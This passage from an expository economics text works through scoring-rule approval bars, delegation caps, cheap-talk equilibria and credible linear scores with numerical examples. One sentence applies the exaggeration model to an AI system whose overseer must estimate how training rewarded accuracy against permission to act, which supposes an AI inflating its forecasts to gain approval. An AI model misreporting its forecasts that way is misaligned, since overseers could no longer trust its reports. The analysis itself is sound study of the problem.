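With a bar at 0.8, the head refuses a project reported at 0.799 and always approves one reported at 0.8. The company may not want such a small difference to settle a decision, so the head might prefer a chance of approval that rises gradually with the report. A continuous rule can still sort the projects perfectly if it stays below the cap, climbs fast enough and reaches 1 at 0.8.

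To find the minimum slope, take any report a between 0.6 and 0.8. The chance of approval can be at most 25(a − 0.6)² there and must be 1 at 0.8, so its average slope between the two reports is at least

[1 − 25(a − 0.6)²]/(0.8 − a) = 25(a − 0.4).

This bound is 5 when a = 0.6 and approaches 10 as a approaches 0.8. The rule must therefore be able to climb at a rate of 10, meaning that an increase of 0.01 in the report raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points. Lovén and Tarkoma call this minimum the critical slope. For standard scores they give the formula

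(β/γ)G″(r₀)(r₀ − p_min),

where G is the convex function behind the score and p_min is the break-even probability. For the Brier rule G″ = 2, so the formula gives 25 × 2 × 0.2 = 10, in agreement with the direct calculation. With the logarithmic rule and the same ratio, the critical slope is about 16.6.

A slope of 10 is also enough. The head can refuse all reports up to 0.7 and then raise the chance of approval in a straight line to 1 at 0.8. Engineers respond just as they do to the abrupt bar, and none sends a report between 0.7 and 0.8, so in practice the head never has to approve at random.

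A rule that levels off smoothly as it reaches 1 cannot be exact, because an engineer could report slightly less than 0.8 and improve her accuracy while barely lowering her chance of approval. The head can make the resulting loss as small as he likes by confining the levelling-off to a narrow range of reports.

If the company limits the slope to less than 10, he must make some mistakes. One reasonable rule approves as often as possible without exceeding either the slope limit or the cap that keeps out bad projects. With a maximum slope of 8, an engineer who believes 0.61 reports 0.77 and wins approval 72 per cent of the time. If she reported a higher number, she would lose more in accuracy than she would gain from the extra chance of approval. The table shows the results of this rule when all beliefs are equally likely.

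| Maximum slope | Chance of approval just above break-even | Belief from which approval is certain | Share of the gain from sorting lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.621 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.645 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.5% |

When the shortfall in slope is small, the loss grows roughly with its cube. A larger shortfall affects more engineers, lowers each one's chance of approval further, and extends the mistakes to projects that are worth more to the head. Lovén and Tarkoma have not found the best approval rule below the critical slope. For the Brier rule with equally likely beliefs, they show that near the critical slope no approval rule can cut the loss below about a quarter of the loss under this one.

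### Right decisions and true forecasts

The head loses nothing from the exaggeration because he uses the report only to decide on approval. An insurer who also relied on the forecasts would charge too little. It would read a report of 0.8 as a 20 per cent risk of failure, but the engineers who send that report have beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8. If all beliefs are equally likely, their projects fail 30 per cent of the time. Averaging several engineers' forecasts would not help, because they all exaggerate in the same direction.

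An insurer that knew the head's rule could correct the average, but it could not distinguish a project with a 0.62 chance of success from one with a 0.78 chance. Under the linear rule q(r) = r, it could recover both figures by subtracting 0.02 from each report. A linear approval rule sorts the projects badly, but it preserves all the information in the reports, some of which is lost under a rule that sorts perfectly.

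Checking the forecasts against results takes time because the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². An average exaggeration of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 outcomes to detect. The insurer might notice sooner that a fifth of all reports are exactly 0.8, but this would not identify which engineers had exaggerated.

### Charging for approval

A charge for approval would make the reports honest. If the head could add one, he could lower the bar to 0.6 and deduct 0.04, in the same units, from an engineer's accuracy pay whenever he approved her project. This is Boutilier's compensation rule, which Lovén and Tarkoma use as a benchmark. Every payment rule that makes everyone honest deducts the value of approval this way, so changing the score without adding the charge would not be enough.

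The head approves exactly the projects above 0.6 with either method, so the charge does not improve his decisions. It also makes the engineers worse off unless the company returns the money some other way. An engineer who believes 0.9 keeps the full benefit of approval under the higher bar but pays for it under the charge. But when approval is worth too much for any bar to work, the charge does improve decisions. With a ratio of 0.25, a charge of 0.25 still sorts the projects perfectly.

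Economists often study only truthful arrangements because, by the revelation principle, a truthful arrangement can reproduce the outcome of any other. The principle holds here, but the truthful version of the higher bar requires a charge that the head has no power to impose. Without that charge, he could ensure honesty only by approving all reports with the same probability. Lies can also carry costs that no payment offsets. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) studies costly misreporting and cites work by Kephart and Conitzer on when a designer loses nothing by requiring the truth in such cases.

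### When the head misjudges the prize

The bar is only as accurate as the head's estimate of what approval is worth. Suppose he sets the bar at 0.8, but the true ratio is 0.09. Engineers will then exaggerate by up to 0.3, and he will approve every project above 0.5. If the ratio is 0.01, they will exaggerate by at most 0.1, and he will refuse good projects between 0.6 and 0.7. Either way, he loses about 6 per cent of the gain from sorting. With a smaller error, such as a true ratio of 0.05, he loses only about 0.3 per cent.

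If half the engineers have a ratio of 0.01 and half a ratio of 0.09, no single bar suits both groups. When all beliefs are equally likely, the best single bar is still 0.8, and it again loses about 6 per cent. For an AI system, the overseer would have to estimate the ratio from how training rewarded accuracy and permission to act.

When stakes are private, a receiver who can charge for approval can also use the rules Cowgill analyses, which in effect set a price for action at each forecast. A manager takes the action if her stake is at least as large as the price, and otherwise keeps the payment she would receive without the action. She has no reason to misstate her forecast or her stake. But two managers with the same forecast can get different decisions because one wants the action more.

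### Forecasts about several things

Suppose a project has two parts, and the company applies the Brier rule to a separate forecast for each. A misreport lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the reported pair of probabilities and the true pair, so engineers will still move their reports by up to 0.2, toward the nearest pair that would be approved. The head should therefore shrink the region of reports he approves by 0.2 all along its boundary.

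This works exactly when the boundary is a straight line, except near probabilities of 0 or 1. It fails at corners. If each part must have at least a 0.6 chance of success, the shrunken region requires reports of at least 0.8 for each. An engineer who believes 0.65 for both parts would have to give up 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 in expected score to report 0.8 for both. That is more than approval is worth to her, so the head refuses a project he would like to approve. He could include her by approving reports of 0.75 for both parts, but then someone who believes 0.58 for one part and 0.75 for the other would also report 0.75 for both to get approval.

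Under other scores, the penalty for a misreport also depends on its direction and on the engineer's true beliefs, so a uniform margin doesn't work. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open how the critical slope extends to such forecasts.

### A head who cannot commit

So far the head has announced his rule in advance and kept to it. The bar at 0.8 can work even without that commitment. When he sees a report of 0.8, he knows the project's chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.8, so he wants to approve it. He also wants to refuse anyone who reports less than 0.6, because those reports are truthful.

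The difficulty is a report such as 0.7, which nobody is supposed to send. If the decision-maker believed it, he would approve, and engineers with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6 would start sending it. So he must suspect that it comes from someone at or below the break-even point, which is reasonable because an engineer whose belief is 0.6 would gain the most if he approved it.

Without commitment, the bar could also settle too low. Suppose all beliefs are equally likely and everyone expects a bar of 0.7. Engineers with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 report 0.7, and their projects succeed 60 per cent of the time on average, so the head is just willing to approve them. He would prefer a bar of 0.8, but he cannot change everyone's expectations by himself. A bar above 0.8 would not last, because some engineers with beliefs slightly above 0.6 would then report honestly, and he would want to approve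 their projects.

Lovén and Tarkoma note that without commitment the bar can move, but an affine rule still cannot sort the projects sharply. Flatter rules depend more on the head keeping his promise. With a maximum slope of 8, he can infer from a report of 0.77 that the engineer believes 0.61. He has promised to refuse her 28 per cent of the time, but once he has read the report he would rather approve.

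## Action sets offered without payment

The engineers in the last example lost part of an accuracy bonus when they exaggerated. Without such a bonus, the expert loses no money by misreporting, and the receiver can influence her only through the actions he takes in response. If he commits to a decision rule, he is in effect letting her choose her favourite from a set of actions. Economists call this delegation.

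### From a decision rule to a set of actions

In the running example, suppose the expert can report any number r from 0 to 1, and the receiver promises to take the action r − 0.1. She wants θ + 0.1, so she reports θ + 0.2 in every state up to 0.8. In higher states she reports 1 and gets 0.9. The result would be the same if he dropped the reports and let her choose any action from −0.1 to 0.9. *Assignment mechanisms with public preferences and independent types* (Silva, 2021) credits Holmström with the general point that a receiver with one expert can do no better than offer her a set of actions, or of lotteries over actions, to choose from.

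The receiver can offer any non-empty set that is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary points. The set "every action below 0.9" is not closed, and an expert who wanted 0.95 would have no best choice from it, because she could always get a little closer to 0.9. A closed set always contains an action nearest to her ideal, so both sides know what will happen in every state. Under commitment, the set doesn't have to meet any other condition. The receiver can include actions he will regret, because he has promised not to reconsider.

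Offering a set of actions without payment can produce only some decision rules. If the action lay below the expert's ideal and rose smoothly with her report, she would report a slightly higher state. So wherever the action varies smoothly with the state, it must equal her ideal, θ + b. Elsewhere it stays constant or jumps. A jump from x to y happens in the state where her ideal is halfway between them. No set of actions can implement the compromise θ + b/2, although payments could.

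Lotteries can produce that compromise on average, at a high price. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, write μ for the average action in each state and μ′ for the rate at which it rises. To keep the expert honest, the variance of the action must then rise at the rate

2(θ + b − μ)μ′.

For the compromise θ + 0.05 this rate is 0.1, so the variance is at least 0.1θ, or 0.05 on average. The receiver would lose 0.0525 in total, compared with 0.01 if he let the expert choose freely. The randomness serves the same purpose as a payment, but it makes both sides worse off. Kováč and Mylovanov showed in 2009 that no lottery improves on the best interval of actions when losses are quadratic, the bias is constant, and the distribution of states meets a condition that the running example satisfies.

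### The best cap

Suppose the receiver offers every action up to a cap c. An expert who wants less than c takes her ideal action, so a small change in the cap affects only the experts who want more than c, all of whom take c. The receiver's loss from this group is smallest when c equals their average state.

The cap binds in states from c − b to 1. These states are equally likely, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting this equal to c gives

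c = 1 − b.

With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9. It binds in states above 0.8, which average 0.9. In lower states the action is always 0.1 too high, which costs b². The receiver's expected loss is

b² − (4/3)b³,

or about 0.0087. The promise to take r − 0.1 has the same effect, because reports stop at 1.

The cap falls as the bias grows. When b reaches 0.5, the cap is also 0.5, and the expert has no choice left because she never wants a lower action. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the corresponding condition for other distributions and for biases that vary with the state. The cap is the receiver's preferred action given that the cap binds.

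Misjudging the bias adds little to the receiver's loss. If he sets the cap at 0.9 when the bias b is really 0.2, his loss is 0.0310, compared with 0.0293 under the correct cap of 0.8.

He also gains nothing from removing actions below the cap. Suppose he cuts out a stretch of width g. Experts whose ideals lie in the lower half of the gap move down, which brings the action closer to what he wants, and those in the upper half move up. Compare two experts who each move by a distance s, one down and one up. Together they used to cost him 2b², and now they cost him

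(b − s)² + (b + s)² = 2b² + 2s².

Adding up these extra losses across the gap gives g³/12. Ball and Gao credit Holmström with proving in 1977 that an interval is optimal in this case, with quadratic losses, a constant bias and equally likely states.

### When a gap in the set helps

The comparison of two experts assumed that they were equally common. If lower states are much more common than higher ones, more experts move down than up, and the receiver can gain from a gap. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao's condition for an interval is f′/f > −1/b, where f is the density of the state. With b = 0.1, the density would have to fall by about 10 per cent for every 0.01 increase in the state before a gap could help. With b = 0.4, a fall of about 2.5 per cent would be enough.

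A gap in the action set can also help when the expert responds too weakly to the state. For example, a cautious manager's ideal action might be 0.375 + 0.25θ. She agrees with the receiver in state 0.5, but in other states she wants to move only a quarter as far from 0.5 as he does. If he lets her choose freely, he loses 0.0469 on average. If he offers her only 0.25 and 0.75, she takes 0.25 in states below 0.5 and 0.75 in states above it, and his average loss falls to 0.0208.

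Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied preferences of this kind and found that the best rule jumps when the two sides disagree enough. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, restate the threshold for equally likely states. The best action set is an interval if the expert's ideal moves more than half as fast as the receiver's, and it contains at most two actions if her ideal moves less than half as fast. The threshold is one half because of how a small gap in the action set affects the receiver. If his ideal moves k times as fast as the expert's, his loss from the gap is 2 − k times what it would be under a constant bias, so the gap benefits him when k exceeds 2.

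The cautious manager would rather not be consulted. If the receiver took no advice, he would choose 0.5 and her average loss would be 0.0052, compared with 0.0365 under the two extreme actions. Melumad and Shibano found that communication can hurt the informed party whether or not the receiver can commit, and they suggested this harm as a possible reason for legal limits on what decision-makers may ask.

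In the extreme case where the expert's ideal action is the same in every state, she always chooses the same action from an interval, so the receiver learns nothing, as Hu and Lei point out in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022). In their model, the best arrangement lets her propose an option, which the receiver sometimes rejects in favour of the status quo.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterise the best set for quadratic losses more generally, and show that it is an interval when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. They apply this to a monopolist whose costs are unknown to the regulator. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk solve this problem again for linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs. The regulator wants the price to equal marginal cost, and the best policy is a price cap equal to the average cost of the firms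 it binds. If a firm can close rather than sell at a loss, the regulator should set a higher cap, because a low one would drive some useful firms out of the market. The firm can then charge any price up to the cap or a price so high that nobody buys, so its set of options has a gap.

So far the expert has known the state from the start. If she must spend effort to learn it, a gap in the allowed actions can motivate her to do so. In the running example, an expert who knows nothing would choose 0.6, the average state plus her bias. Suppose the receiver removes the actions between 0.5 and 0.7. If she stays ignorant, the closest she can get to her preferred action is now 0.1 away, so learning the state is worth more to her. If she stays ignorant and takes 0.5, the receiver is still better off than without the gap, because 0.5 is his own best guess. If she learns the state, the gap raises his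 expected loss by only 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007. Ball and Gao show that for some amounts of required effort the receiver prefers an expert with a small bias to one with none, because he can remove the action she would choose when ignorant and keep the one he would choose.

He and colleagues also find a gap, but for a receiver who has no idea how likely each state is and so judges a set by his expected loss in the worst state. In the running example, no single set beats free choice, which loses 0.01 in every state, but the receiver can do better by drawing the set at random. The best random rule always offers one low default action, never offers the actions just above it, and sometimes offers an interval beyond that gap. With a bias of b = 0.5, the worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, but with b = 0.1 it falls by only about 0.01 per cent.

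### Credible sets without commitment

If the receiver can reconsider after the expert chooses from the set, her choice becomes a message, and he takes whichever action is best given what he learns from it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending one carries no penalty and commits nobody to an action.

An action set is credible if every action in it equals the average of the states in which the expert picks that action from the set. In other words, the set is a fixed point of the procedure that replaces each action with that average. Neither the receiver nor the expert has a reason to depart from such a set. The expert cannot reach any other action by sending an unexpected message, because the receiver can interpret it as one of the expected ones.

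The set with a cap of 0.9 fails this test because the receiver would reconsider every action below the cap. Only the cap equals the average of the states in which the expert chooses it.

Repeating the procedure with two actions leads to a credible set. If the actions start at 0.25 and 0.75, the expert switches between them when her ideal is 0.5, which happens in state 0.4. The average states on either side of 0.4 are 0.2 and 0.7, so these become the new actions. She now switches in state 0.35, and the averages become 0.175 and 0.675. The switching state then moves to 0.325 and converges to 0.3, while the actions converge to 0.15 and 0.65.

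Even if each action in a set is best for its part of some division of the states, the set can fail to be credible if the expert would divide the states differently. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk give an example with an unbiased expert. A receiver who learns only whether the state is above or below 1/3 would take 2/3 if it is above and 1/6 if it is below. But if he offered the expert those two actions, she would switch between them at state 5/12, halfway between the actions. If she chose 1/6, he would then want to take 5/24 instead. The same two actions are credible for an expert with a bias of 1/12, who does switch at state 1/3.

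### Why a constant bias leaves finitely many actions

Take two neighbouring actions x < y in a credible set. The expert is indifferent between them when her ideal is (x + y)/2, so she chooses x only in states up to (x + y)/2 − b. The average of those states, which is x, cannot be higher than the highest of them. Therefore

x ≤ (x + y)/2 − b,

and y − x is at least 2b. This argument uses nothing about how likely each state is. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2023), in *Signaling games in multiple dimensions*, prove a general version of it. Since all the actions lie between 0 and 1, a bias of 0.1 allows at most six of them, whatever the distribution.

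Equal likelihood lowers the number further. Let two neighbouring intervals of states meet at t, with lengths ℓ₁ below and ℓ₂ above. The receiver takes the midpoint of each, so the actions are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2. The expert's ideal at t is t + b, and she is indifferent only if that is halfway between the two actions. This requires

ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. The growing intervals remove her incentive to exaggerate, because moving up to the next message would take the action too far. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths must add up to 1:

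Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. Their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7, which again gives the actions 0.15 and 0.65.

This is Crawford and Sobel's result for the running example. They proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and corrected them, and the theorem still holds. Three actions are possible when the bias is below 1/12, and four when it is below 1/24. At 1/4 or above, only the action 0.5 is credible, so advice is useless. A receiver who can commit to a cap still gains from an expert with a bias between 1/4 and 1/2.

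The single action 0.5 is also credible when the bias is small. If the receiver ignores every message, the expert has no reason to make her messages informative, and if they are uninformative, he is right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the expert learns the state both sides prefer the credible set with the most actions. For quadratic losses and a constant bias b, this follows from the definition of credibility, which makes each action equal the average of the states in which she chooses it, so that her expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². But the definition does not guarantee that they will settle on the set they both prefer.

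Finely graded communication is possible if the expert's bias is zero in some state. Suppose her ideal action in state θ is 1.125θ − 0.0625. She agrees with the receiver in state 0.5 and wants a slightly more extreme action than he does in every other state. A credible set can then contain infinitely many actions. The intervals of states above 0.5 run from 0.75 to 1, from 0.625 to 0.75, from 0.5625 to 0.625 and so on, halving each time, and the intervals below 0.5 mirror them. The receiver loses only about 0.003. Dilmé credits Alonso and Matouschek with discovering such equilibria for linear biases, and Gordon with extending them to other outward biases. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) uses this result and its counterpart, that a bias always in the same direction allows only finitely many messages.

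### What each improvement requires

The table gives average losses from the decision when b = 0.1, excluding any payment.

| Arrangement | Receiver's loss | Expert's loss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0933 | Nothing |
| Credible actions 0.15 and 0.65 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | A shared understanding of two messages |
| Expert chooses freely | 0.0100 | 0 | A promise not to overrule her |
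| Cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 | The same promise, and a cap that holds |
| Linear payment | 0 | 0.0100 | A promise to pay, and a known bias |

The two credible actions remove 63 per cent of the loss the receiver would have without advice, and he does not have to promise anything. The receiver needs to know the size of the bias to interpret the messages correctly, and the expert needs to know how he will interpret them.

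The cap reduces the remaining loss by more than two thirds, but the receiver must resist correcting the expert's choice in eight states out of ten. If she expects him to correct it, she will choose a higher action to begin with, and the arrangement fails. He can make his promise not to intervene easier to keep by giving up the power to do so, for example by writing her authority into the organisation's rules. Most of the benefit comes from that transfer of authority, since the cap reduces the loss by only another 0.0013.

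Commitment cuts the receiver's loss by a larger proportion when the bias is small. With b = 0.01, the receiver loses 0.0033 under the best credible set, which has seven actions, and 0.0001 under the best cap. In Dilmé's approximation for a small constant bias and equally likely states, the interval containing state θ has a length of about √(8bθ), which shrinks much more slowly than b. The loss from credible messages is therefore roughly b/3, compared with roughly b² under a cap.

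The linear payment removes the remaining decision loss, as long as the receiver can pay or charge the expert and keeps his promise to do so.

A binding promise by the expert would work as well as a payment. When the receiver responds optimally to her messages, her expected loss equals his plus b², so she is better off the more he learns. Kazıklı and colleagues note that an expert who could commit in advance to a reporting rule would choose to reveal everything. In the running example, this would reduce her expected loss from 0.0408 to 0.01 and his to zero. But once she knows the state, she wants to exaggerate, so someone else must be able to enforce her promise.

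Two people who deal with each other repeatedly can partly replace these promises with the threat of worse cooperation later. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the same quadratic model but allows only threats that the two would not later agree to drop. If both people are patient enough, they can sustain an action slightly below the compromise θ + b/2, which no single offer of an action set can produce. With b = 0.1, the receiver's average loss is then just under 0.0025, less than a third of his loss under the best cap.

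## Credible one-number summaries when interests agree

In the running example, an expert with no bias would tell the receiver exactly what she knows, because he would then take the action she wants. She may not do so if she has to compress a two-dimensional state into one number. In *Credible Scores*, later revised as *Simple Communication*, Bizzotto and Hancart (2025) study this problem for an expert and a receiver who share a quadratic loss.

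### How a conflict arises

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the budgets that two products need, measured as deviations from their averages. They are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The receiver sets the budgets a₁ and a₂, and he and the expert both lose

4(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)².

If he learns nothing, he leaves both budgets at their averages, and the expected loss is 5.

Suppose they agree that she will report the sum, θ₁ + θ₂. The receiver cannot tell which product needs the money, so he splits it equally. Given an equal split, the expert wants each product to get (4θ₁ + θ₂)/5, because an error on the first product adds four times as much to the loss as the same error on the second. When the true needs are 1 and 0, an honest report of 1 gives each product 0.5, for a loss of 1.25. If she reports 1.6, each product gets 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.8.

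The receiver gains from this lie as much as she does, but it changes what her reports mean. Once he realises she is reporting a multiple of 4θ₁ + θ₂, he will give the first product four times as much as the second. She will then prefer to report a multiple of 16θ₁ + θ₂. In general, if the score is w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, he sets the two budgets in the ratio w₁ to w₂, and she wants to report 4w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ instead. The two scores are equivalent only if one weight is zero.

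| Agreed score | Receiver's budgets | Score the expert would rather use | Expected loss if she is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ | Equal | 4θ₁ + θ₂ | 2.50 |
| 4θ₁ + θ₂ | 4 to 1 | 16θ₁ + θ₂ | 1.18 |
| 16θ₁ + θ₂ | 16 to 1 | 64θ₁ + θ₂ | 1.01 |
| θ₁ | All to the first | θ₁ | 1 |
| θ₂ | All to the second | θ₂ | 4 |

Reporting θ₁ alone is credible. The receiver sets the first budget equal to the report and leaves the second at its average, since θ₁ tells him nothing about θ₂. The expert can affect only the first budget, and she wants it to be right. Reporting θ₂ alone is credible for the same reason, even though both would much prefer a report on the first product. If she reported θ₁ while he still took the number to be θ₂, he would set the second budget equal to θ₁ and leave the first at its average.

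The bad arrangement is unstable, however. If the agreed score gives the first product even a hundredth of the weight of the second, that relative weight quadruples each time the receiver adjusts to the expert's reports and she adjusts in response. After five rounds, the first product has about ten times the weight of the second.

### Which summaries to allow

A single number can in principle encode two numbers. If the needs were 0.27 and 0.84, the expert could alternate their digits and report 0.2874, and a receiver who knew the code would recover both. The expert could also divide θ₁ into four ranges and θ₂ into two, number the eight combinations, and report the number of the one that applies. With well-chosen ranges, the expected loss is about 0.83, less than if she reported θ₁ exactly. This code is credible because, in each dimension, the receiver takes the average of the states in the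 reported range and the expert prefers the nearest average.

Unlike ordinary summaries such as a total or a weighted average, which change gradually as the state changes, these codes can jump when one budget changes slightly. A continuous score cannot convey both budgets exactly, because no continuous function gives a different number to every point in the plane. The expert might still report a continuous index in bands, as a teacher turns exam marks into letter grades.

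Bizzotto and Hancart prove that under quadratic loss every credible score is either linear in the state or discrete. If the state can lie anywhere in the plane, the result for continuous scores and their banded versions follows from the geometry of nearest points.

### Why curved scores fail

If we double the scale for the first budget, the weighted loss becomes ordinary squared distance, so the expert chooses the point in the action set nearest to the state. The receiver wants each action to be the average of the states that lead to it. These two requirements together are the fixed-point condition for a credible action set, applied to a plane and an unbiased expert.

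Statisticians use the same condition when they draw a curve through the middle of a cloud of data. Tarpey and Flury (1996), in *Self-Consistency*, trace the term "self-consistency" to Hastie and Stuetzle, who in 1989 used it for curves on which every point is the mean of the data projecting onto it. Tarpey and Flury extend the definition to any random summary Y of a random quantity X, requiring that the average of X given Y equal Y.

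An action set fails, for example, when the two products have equal weight and the receiver must choose from the parabola of budgets (t, t²), with t as the score. The state (0, 2) is equally close to (1.22, 1.5) and (−1.22, 1.5). Near that state, the expert reports about 1.22 if the first product needs slightly more than its average and about −1.22 if it needs slightly less, so her score is not continuous. The receiver would also want to leave the parabola. The expert reports zero exactly when the first product needs its average and the second needs at most 0.5 more than its average. After such a report, he would like to set the second budget at about −0.99, but the parabola requires zero.

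Every bent action set has the first of these problems. By a theorem usually credited to Motzkin, if a closed set is missing part of the segment between two of its points, then some state has two nearest actions in the set. States on either side of that state lead to different actions, so a continuous score would need two values there. A credible action set must therefore contain the whole segment between any two of its points. It cannot cover an area, because the expert would then have to give a different number to every state in that area. That leaves a single point, a segment, a ray or a whole line.

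If the actions formed a segment or a ray, all the states beyond an endpoint would lead to the action at that endpoint. The average of those states lies further out, so the receiver would prefer an action further out too. The actions must therefore form a whole line, unless the receiver takes the same action whatever the report. The states nearest to a given point on a line form the perpendicular through that point. States with the same score therefore lie on parallel straight lines, so the score is linear up to a relabelling of its values.

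If a score reports only which band a continuous index falls in, the bands must be parallel strips, so the score is a coarsened version of a linear one. The states at which the expert is indifferent between two actions form a straight line, halfway between the actions and perpendicular to the segment joining them. Kazıklı and colleagues derive the corresponding boundary for a biased expert, whose bias shifts the line to one side. Unless all the actions lie on one line, at least three of the regions formed by these boundaries meet at a corner. But a continuous index has nearly the same value everywhere around that corner, so at most two bands can meet there. The actions must therefore lie on one line, which makes the boundaries parallel.

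An expert cannot report exactly up to some point and in bands beyond it. States just past the last exact report would be closer to that report's action than to any other, so the receiver would want to move the action towards those states.

### Exceptions on a disc and a circle

A curved score can be credible if some states are impossible. Beinert, Bërdëllima and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dynamical System of Principal Curves in R^d*, consider points spread evenly over a quarter of a disc with radius 1. The quarter circle of radius 2/3 is self-consistent for this distribution. With equal weights on the two budgets, the expert would report the ratio of the two needs, which gives the direction of the state from the corner of the region. The receiver would then choose the point at distance 2/3 from the corner in that direction. The perpendiculars to this curve meet only at the corner, so every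 state inside the region has a single nearest action.

Beinert and colleagues derive a test for such curves. In two dimensions, let u be the distance from the curve along a perpendicular, counted as positive towards the inside of the bend. The curvature at each point must equal

(average of u)/(average of u²),

where the averages weight positions along the perpendicular by the density of states. On the quarter disc these averages are 1/6 and 1/9. Their ratio is 3/2, the curvature of a circle with radius 2/3. The average of u need not be zero because neighbouring perpendiculars spread apart on the outside of a bend, so a narrow bundle of them contains more of the outer states. Beinert and colleagues also show a parabola in a square that fails the condition, however finely they divide the states.

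Even when every state is possible, a curved score can be credible if it can jump. With normal states and equal weights, the expert could report the direction of the state as an angle, and the receiver could choose the point in that direction on a circle of radius 1.25. The expected loss is 0.43, compared with 1 under any linear score. This score jumps from 360 degrees to zero between neighbouring states. Any theorem that limits credible scores to linear and discrete ones has to exclude such cases through its assumptions about states and scores.

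### The best and worst linear scores

When the state is normally distributed, Bizzotto and Hancart find that the credible linear scores are the best and the worst of all linear scores. In the example, an honest report of w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ leaves an expected loss of

1 + 3w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²).

This is smallest, at 1, when the expert reports only the first product's needs, and largest, at 4, when she reports only the second's. Bizzotto and Hancart wrote in the 2025 abstract that the credible linear scores include the best and the worst. By February 2026, they described those two as the only credible linear scores.

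The best and worst linear scores are both credible. On the scale that makes the loss an ordinary squared distance, the receiver's actions form a line through the average state, and the expected loss is the variance of the state perpendicular to that line. If the state's position along the line is correlated with its position perpendicular to it, rotating the line slightly in one direction lowers the loss. The correlation also gives the receiver a reason to leave the line, because the report would help him predict the perpendicular error. When the correlation is zero, he has no such reason, and the loss is at a maximum or a minimum. In two dimensions, only the best and worst lines have zero correlation, unless the variance is the same in every direction, in which case all linear scores are credible and equally good.

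Lipnowski and Ravid describe the result in terms of eigenvectors of the loss matrix after adjusting it for the covariance of the state. Statisticians call these directions principal components. When the two needs are correlated, the credible scores are no longer the individual budgets. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the weights are still 4 and 1. An expert asked to report only θ₁ would know that the receiver also used her number to predict θ₂, so she would shade it to improve his prediction. The best credible score is about θ₁ + 0.15θ₂, with an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for an honest report of θ₁ alone. The worst credible score is about θ₂ − 0.61θ₁, with an expected loss of 4.30.

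For normal states, bands must follow the same directions. *Principal Points and Self-Consistent Points of Elliptic Distributions* proves that if self-consistent points lie on a line through the average, that line is a principal component. In the original example, the expert could report only whether the first product needs more or less than its average. The receiver would then move that product's budget up or down by 0.80, for an expected loss of 2.45. A high-or-low report about the second product is also credible, but with an expected loss of 4.36. The paper also proves that, among sets with the same number of points on a line, the best set follows the component with the largest variance. Two points always lie on a line, so with two messages the pair can do no better than the high-or-low report about the first product.

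### What commitment adds

With normal states, an expert who could commit to one linear score would choose θ₁, which she would report honestly even without the commitment. She and the receiver do worse only if they settle on the wrong convention. If their convention is to report θ₂, a commitment to report the sum instead would lower their loss from 4 to 2.5, although the sum is not credible.

Under other distributions, the best linear score can require commitment. Suppose the two needs are independent, uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and equally weighted. The credible linear scores are then the first need, the second need, their sum and their difference, each with an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. With commitment, the best linear score is 3θ₁ + θ₂, or its counterpart with the needs exchanged or reversed. It lowers the expected loss by about 7 per cent, to 0.0772.

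The receiver does better under this score because he learns more from reports near its extremes. A report close to zero means both needs are close to zero, and a report close to 4 means both are close to 1. His best budgets follow a path from (0, 0) to (1/6, 1/2), then across to (5/6, 1/2) and up to (1, 1).

The bend also gives the expert a reason to lie in some states. If the needs are 0.5 and 0, an honest report of 1.5 leads to budgets of 1/3 and 1/2, for a loss of 0.278. A false report of 0.3 leads to budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, for a smaller loss of 0.225. A binding promise would stop her from lying in such states, and the receiver could then rely on the score in all the others.

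In this example, the credible linear scores are the worst ones. With equal weights and variances, every linear score leaves a loss of 1/12 if the receiver's budgets follow a straight line. He can do better only when his best response is not a straight line, and then the expert no longer wants to report honestly.

A receiver who could commit to an action set would also want to change any curved set that happened to be credible. In *Extremal properties of principal curves in the plane*, Duchamp and Stuetzle (1996) prove that all self-consistent curves of this kind are saddle points of the expected squared distance. Some small change in such a curve's shape therefore lowers the loss, but without commitment the receiver would have no reason to keep to the new shape.

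*On principal curves with a length constraint* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by starting with the best curve of a given length. If this curve were self-consistent, shrinking it by a small fraction ε would raise the expected squared distance only in proportion to ε², and would free some length for an extra piece of curve. The proof shows that the extra piece can reduce the distance by more than the shrinking adds, so the original curve was not the best. The optimal curve is therefore never self-consistent when the length limit binds, and a receiver who promised to choose a point on it would later want to choose one off it.

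### Other distributions, losses and dimensions

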